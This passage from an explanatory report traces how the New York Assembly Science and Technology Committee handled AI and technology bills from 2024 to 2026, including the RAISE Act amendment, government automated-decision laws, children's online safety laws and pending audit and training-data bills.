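The chapter amendment was introduced in the Assembly as A9449 on 6 January 2026. The Speaker referred it to Science and Technology the next day. The committee reported it to Codes on 21 January, and Codes reported it to Ways and Means a week later, according to FastDemocracy's *Relates to transparency and safety requirements for developers of artificial intelligence models*. The Senate passed its version, S8828, by 58–1 on 28 January. The Assembly substituted S8828 for A9449 on 25 February and passed it on 11 March, and Hochul signed it on 27 March as Chapter 96 of 2026, according to PRIA's page on the Senate bill.

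The committee spent 85 days on a text that the amendment later repealed and 14 days on its replacement. It probably had little left to decide on the replacement, because the governor and the legislative leaders had already reached their agreement. S8828 has only one print, and the Assembly could have substituted it for A9449 only if the two bills were identical, so the committee evidently reported the agreed text unchanged.

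The new law gives the committee a small continuing role. From 2028, the office in the Department of Financial Services must produce an annual report on safety incidents and recommend any changes to the law. It must send the report to the committee's chair and ranking minority member, among others.

### Otis's bills on government AI

New York has enacted two laws on state agencies' use of AI, and Otis sponsored both in the Assembly. The first was the LOADinG Act (legislative oversight of automated decision-making in government). The Assembly passed it on 6 June 2024, and Hochul signed it on 21 December as Chapter 674 of that year, according to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 7543*.

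The Science and Technology Committee received the Senate version of the chapter amendment, S822, on 10 February 2025. It became Chapter 96 of 2025. Chapter numbers restart every year, and the unrelated RAISE amendment is also a Chapter 96. The teachers' union NYSUT (2025) dates the change in the law to February, so S822 went from the committee to the governor's signature in at most 18 days.

S822 covers the state's AI inventory and the disclosure of automated tools for employment decisions, and it protects employees' rights under their union contracts. PRIA's *Relates to the disclosure of automated employment decision-making tools* summarizes one provision, effective from 1 July 2025, as barring AI from replacing state workers.

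Otis's second bill, A8295, was broader. Besides the disclosure he describes in his newsletter, it requires government agencies to assess the effects of their automated decision systems. The union NYSUT supported the bill, pointing out that governments were already using AI to process records and determine who qualifies for public benefits, often without oversight or the knowledge of the people affected. Agencies were also considering AI for tutoring and educational counseling.

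A8295 moved much faster than the RAISE Act had. It reached the committee on 12 May 2025, and Otis, the chair, amended his bill on 14 and 23 May. The committee reported it directly to Rules on 29 May, according to Open States. That was six days after the latest print, so the committee presumably used the exception to the seven-day rule. It was also late in the session, when even the RAISE Act went from the committee to final passage in two weeks, so the 17 days A8295 spent in committee don't prove that the chair gave his own bill special treatment.

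Otis amended the bill twice more after it left the committee. The Senate passed its version, S7599-C, unanimously on 12 June. On 16 June the Assembly substituted that version for its own and passed it 143–2. Hochul signed it on 19 December 2025, the same day as the RAISE Act, and it became Chapter 711, as LegiScan's *NY S07599* records.

Hochul also issued an approval memo with Chapter 711. Chapter amendments followed her memos on the LOADinG Act and the RAISE Act, so anyone relying on Chapter 711 should check whether a 2026 law changed it.

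A competing bill, A7278, would prohibit state agencies from using AI to make decisions that affect people's rights, benefits or services, with some exceptions. The Speaker referred it to the committee in March 2025, almost two months before A8295, but it had not passed the Assembly by October. The Legislature thus chose to require disclosure and assessment before considering a general ban.

### Laws that left without a committee vote

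The committee never reported two of the best-known technology laws to pass through it. The SAFE for Kids Act (A8148) restricts personalized social media feeds for people under 18, and the Child Data Protection Act (A8149) restricts the collection and use of their personal data. Both bills reached Science and Technology in October 2023. Their sponsor amended them on 4 June 2024, and they returned to the committee. The next day a change of reference moved both to Ways and Means. Hochul signed them on 20 June.

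The amendments of 4 June restarted the seven-day count in the last days of the session. The RAISE Act left Codes in the same way a year later, two days after Bores, who sits on Codes himself, had amended it. Haste explains both cases well enough, so they do not show that the committee opposed the bills, although the dates alone cannot rule out that the Speaker wanted to avoid a vote.

These bills show that a bill can still pass without being reported by the committee if the leadership wants it to. They also make the committee's record harder to interpret, because a count of only the bills it reported would miss both of the children's laws.

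### Bills still waiting in 2026

Bores's other major bill on AI developers, A6578, would require developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data. It took longer than the RAISE Act. The Speaker referred it to Science and Technology on 6 March 2025, a day after the RAISE Act, and by October only the Assembly had passed it.

The bill returned to the Assembly floor in 2026, where Bores amended it, so the committee did not vote on the final text. The final text drops a separate section on the use of employees' data to train AI that was in the earlier prints, as New York State Senate's *Establishes the artificial intelligence training data transparency act* (2025) shows. The Senate's technology committee approved the Senate version 6–1 in February, according to New York State Senate's *Meeting Agenda*. On 4 June the Senate replaced that version with A6578-B, according to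 FastDemocracy, and both houses have now passed the bill. In mid-November the Legislature's page still showed no signature or veto. That is not unusual, since Hochul signed the LOADinG Act, the RAISE Act and Chapter 711 in the second half of December.

A bill on AI in the news media, the FAIR news act (S8451), moved faster at the end. The Senate passed it on 4 June 2026 and the Assembly passed it the next day, according to FastDemocracy's *Enacts the New York fundamental artificial intelligence requirements in (FAIR) news act*. One day is too short for ordinary committee review of a bill from the other house, so the Assembly probably already had an identical bill on its calendar and substituted the Senate's.

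Chatbot bills also had strong support in the Senate. Its technology committee approved the bill on chatbots for minors in February with no votes against it. Another bill, on liability for chatbots that impersonate licensed professionals, also drew no opposing votes. One member supported each bill with reservations. The bill on minors then went to the Senate Finance Committee.

The Senate sometimes holds up a bill. A3361 would create a temporary commission to study how to regulate AI, robotics and automation. The Science and Technology Committee reported it on 6 May 2025, after 99 days, and the Assembly passed it six days later. The Senate did not act on it that year. The Assembly passed it again on 28 January 2026, and it went back to the Senate's technology committee, according to BillSponsor's *New York Assembly Bill 3361*.

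### Bills that stay in committee

BillTrack50 listed 24 Assembly bills for the committee in October 2025. The governor had signed one, on the security of devices that state agencies buy. Three more had passed the Assembly: the training data bill, the study commission bill and a bill on advertising virtual tokens. The site marked the other 20 as "In Committee".

Counting bills by that label overstates how many were stuck. The label covers the RAISE Act and A8295, which the Assembly had already passed under Senate numbers. It can also refer to a different committee. A8884, on discrimination by AI systems, had moved to Ways and Means by January 2026, according to Smith & Moses' *Relates to the development and use of certain artificial intelligence systems*.

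Some of the most demanding bills had not passed the Assembly. A3356 would require licenses for high-risk advanced AI systems, and A8833 would make developers strictly liable for certain injuries, so victims would not have to prove negligence. The bills that advanced mostly require disclosure or study. This is weak evidence that the committee prefers lighter rules. A8833 arrived on 9 June 2025, three days before the Legislature passed the RAISE Act, so there was hardly time to consider it.

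A11636, sponsored by Jordan Wright, is a clearer case. It would require third parties to verify that AI developers comply with the RAISE Act. Smith & Moses, a bill-tracking site, still listed it in the Science and Technology Committee in July 2026. This bill also came late, as its Senate version dates from 15 May, a month after the deadline for sponsors to request a committee vote.

The dispute over audits predates this bill, as Bores's original RAISE Act would have required one every year. The supporters' basic case for public checks appears in the amended law's findings, which state that not all developers provide consistent and sufficient information about safety. An outside auditor could catch a company whose published account is incomplete or wrong. Hochul's memo objected that the RAISE Act imposed broad duties without enough detail, and that objection applies to audits as well. Each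 large developer writes its own safety framework, so an auditor might confirm that a company had followed its framework without establishing that the framework was any good. Both the findings and the memo were written before A11636, so neither addresses it directly.

The Speaker referred all the bills in this table to Science and Technology first:

| Bill | What happened in the committee | Outcome |
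|---|---|---|
| SAFE for Kids Act (A8148) and Child Data Protection Act (A8149) | No report; moved to Ways and Means on 5 June 2024 | Signed 20 June 2024 |
| AI study commission (A3361) | Reported 6 May 2025 | Passed the Assembly twice; in a Senate committee as of January 2026 |
| RAISE Act (A6453) | Reported to Codes on 29 May 2025 | Signed 19 December 2025 as S6953-B |
| Automated decisions by government agencies (A8295) | Reported to Rules on 29 May 2025 | Signed 19 December 2025 as S7599-C |
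| RAISE chapter amendment (A9449) | Reported to Codes on 21 January 2026 | Signed 27 March 2026 as S8828 |
| AI training data transparency act (A6578) | Left the committee by October 2025 | Passed both houses; no signature or veto as of mid-November 2026 |
| Third-party checks under the RAISE Act (A11636) | Still there in July 2026 | Not passed as of July 2026 |
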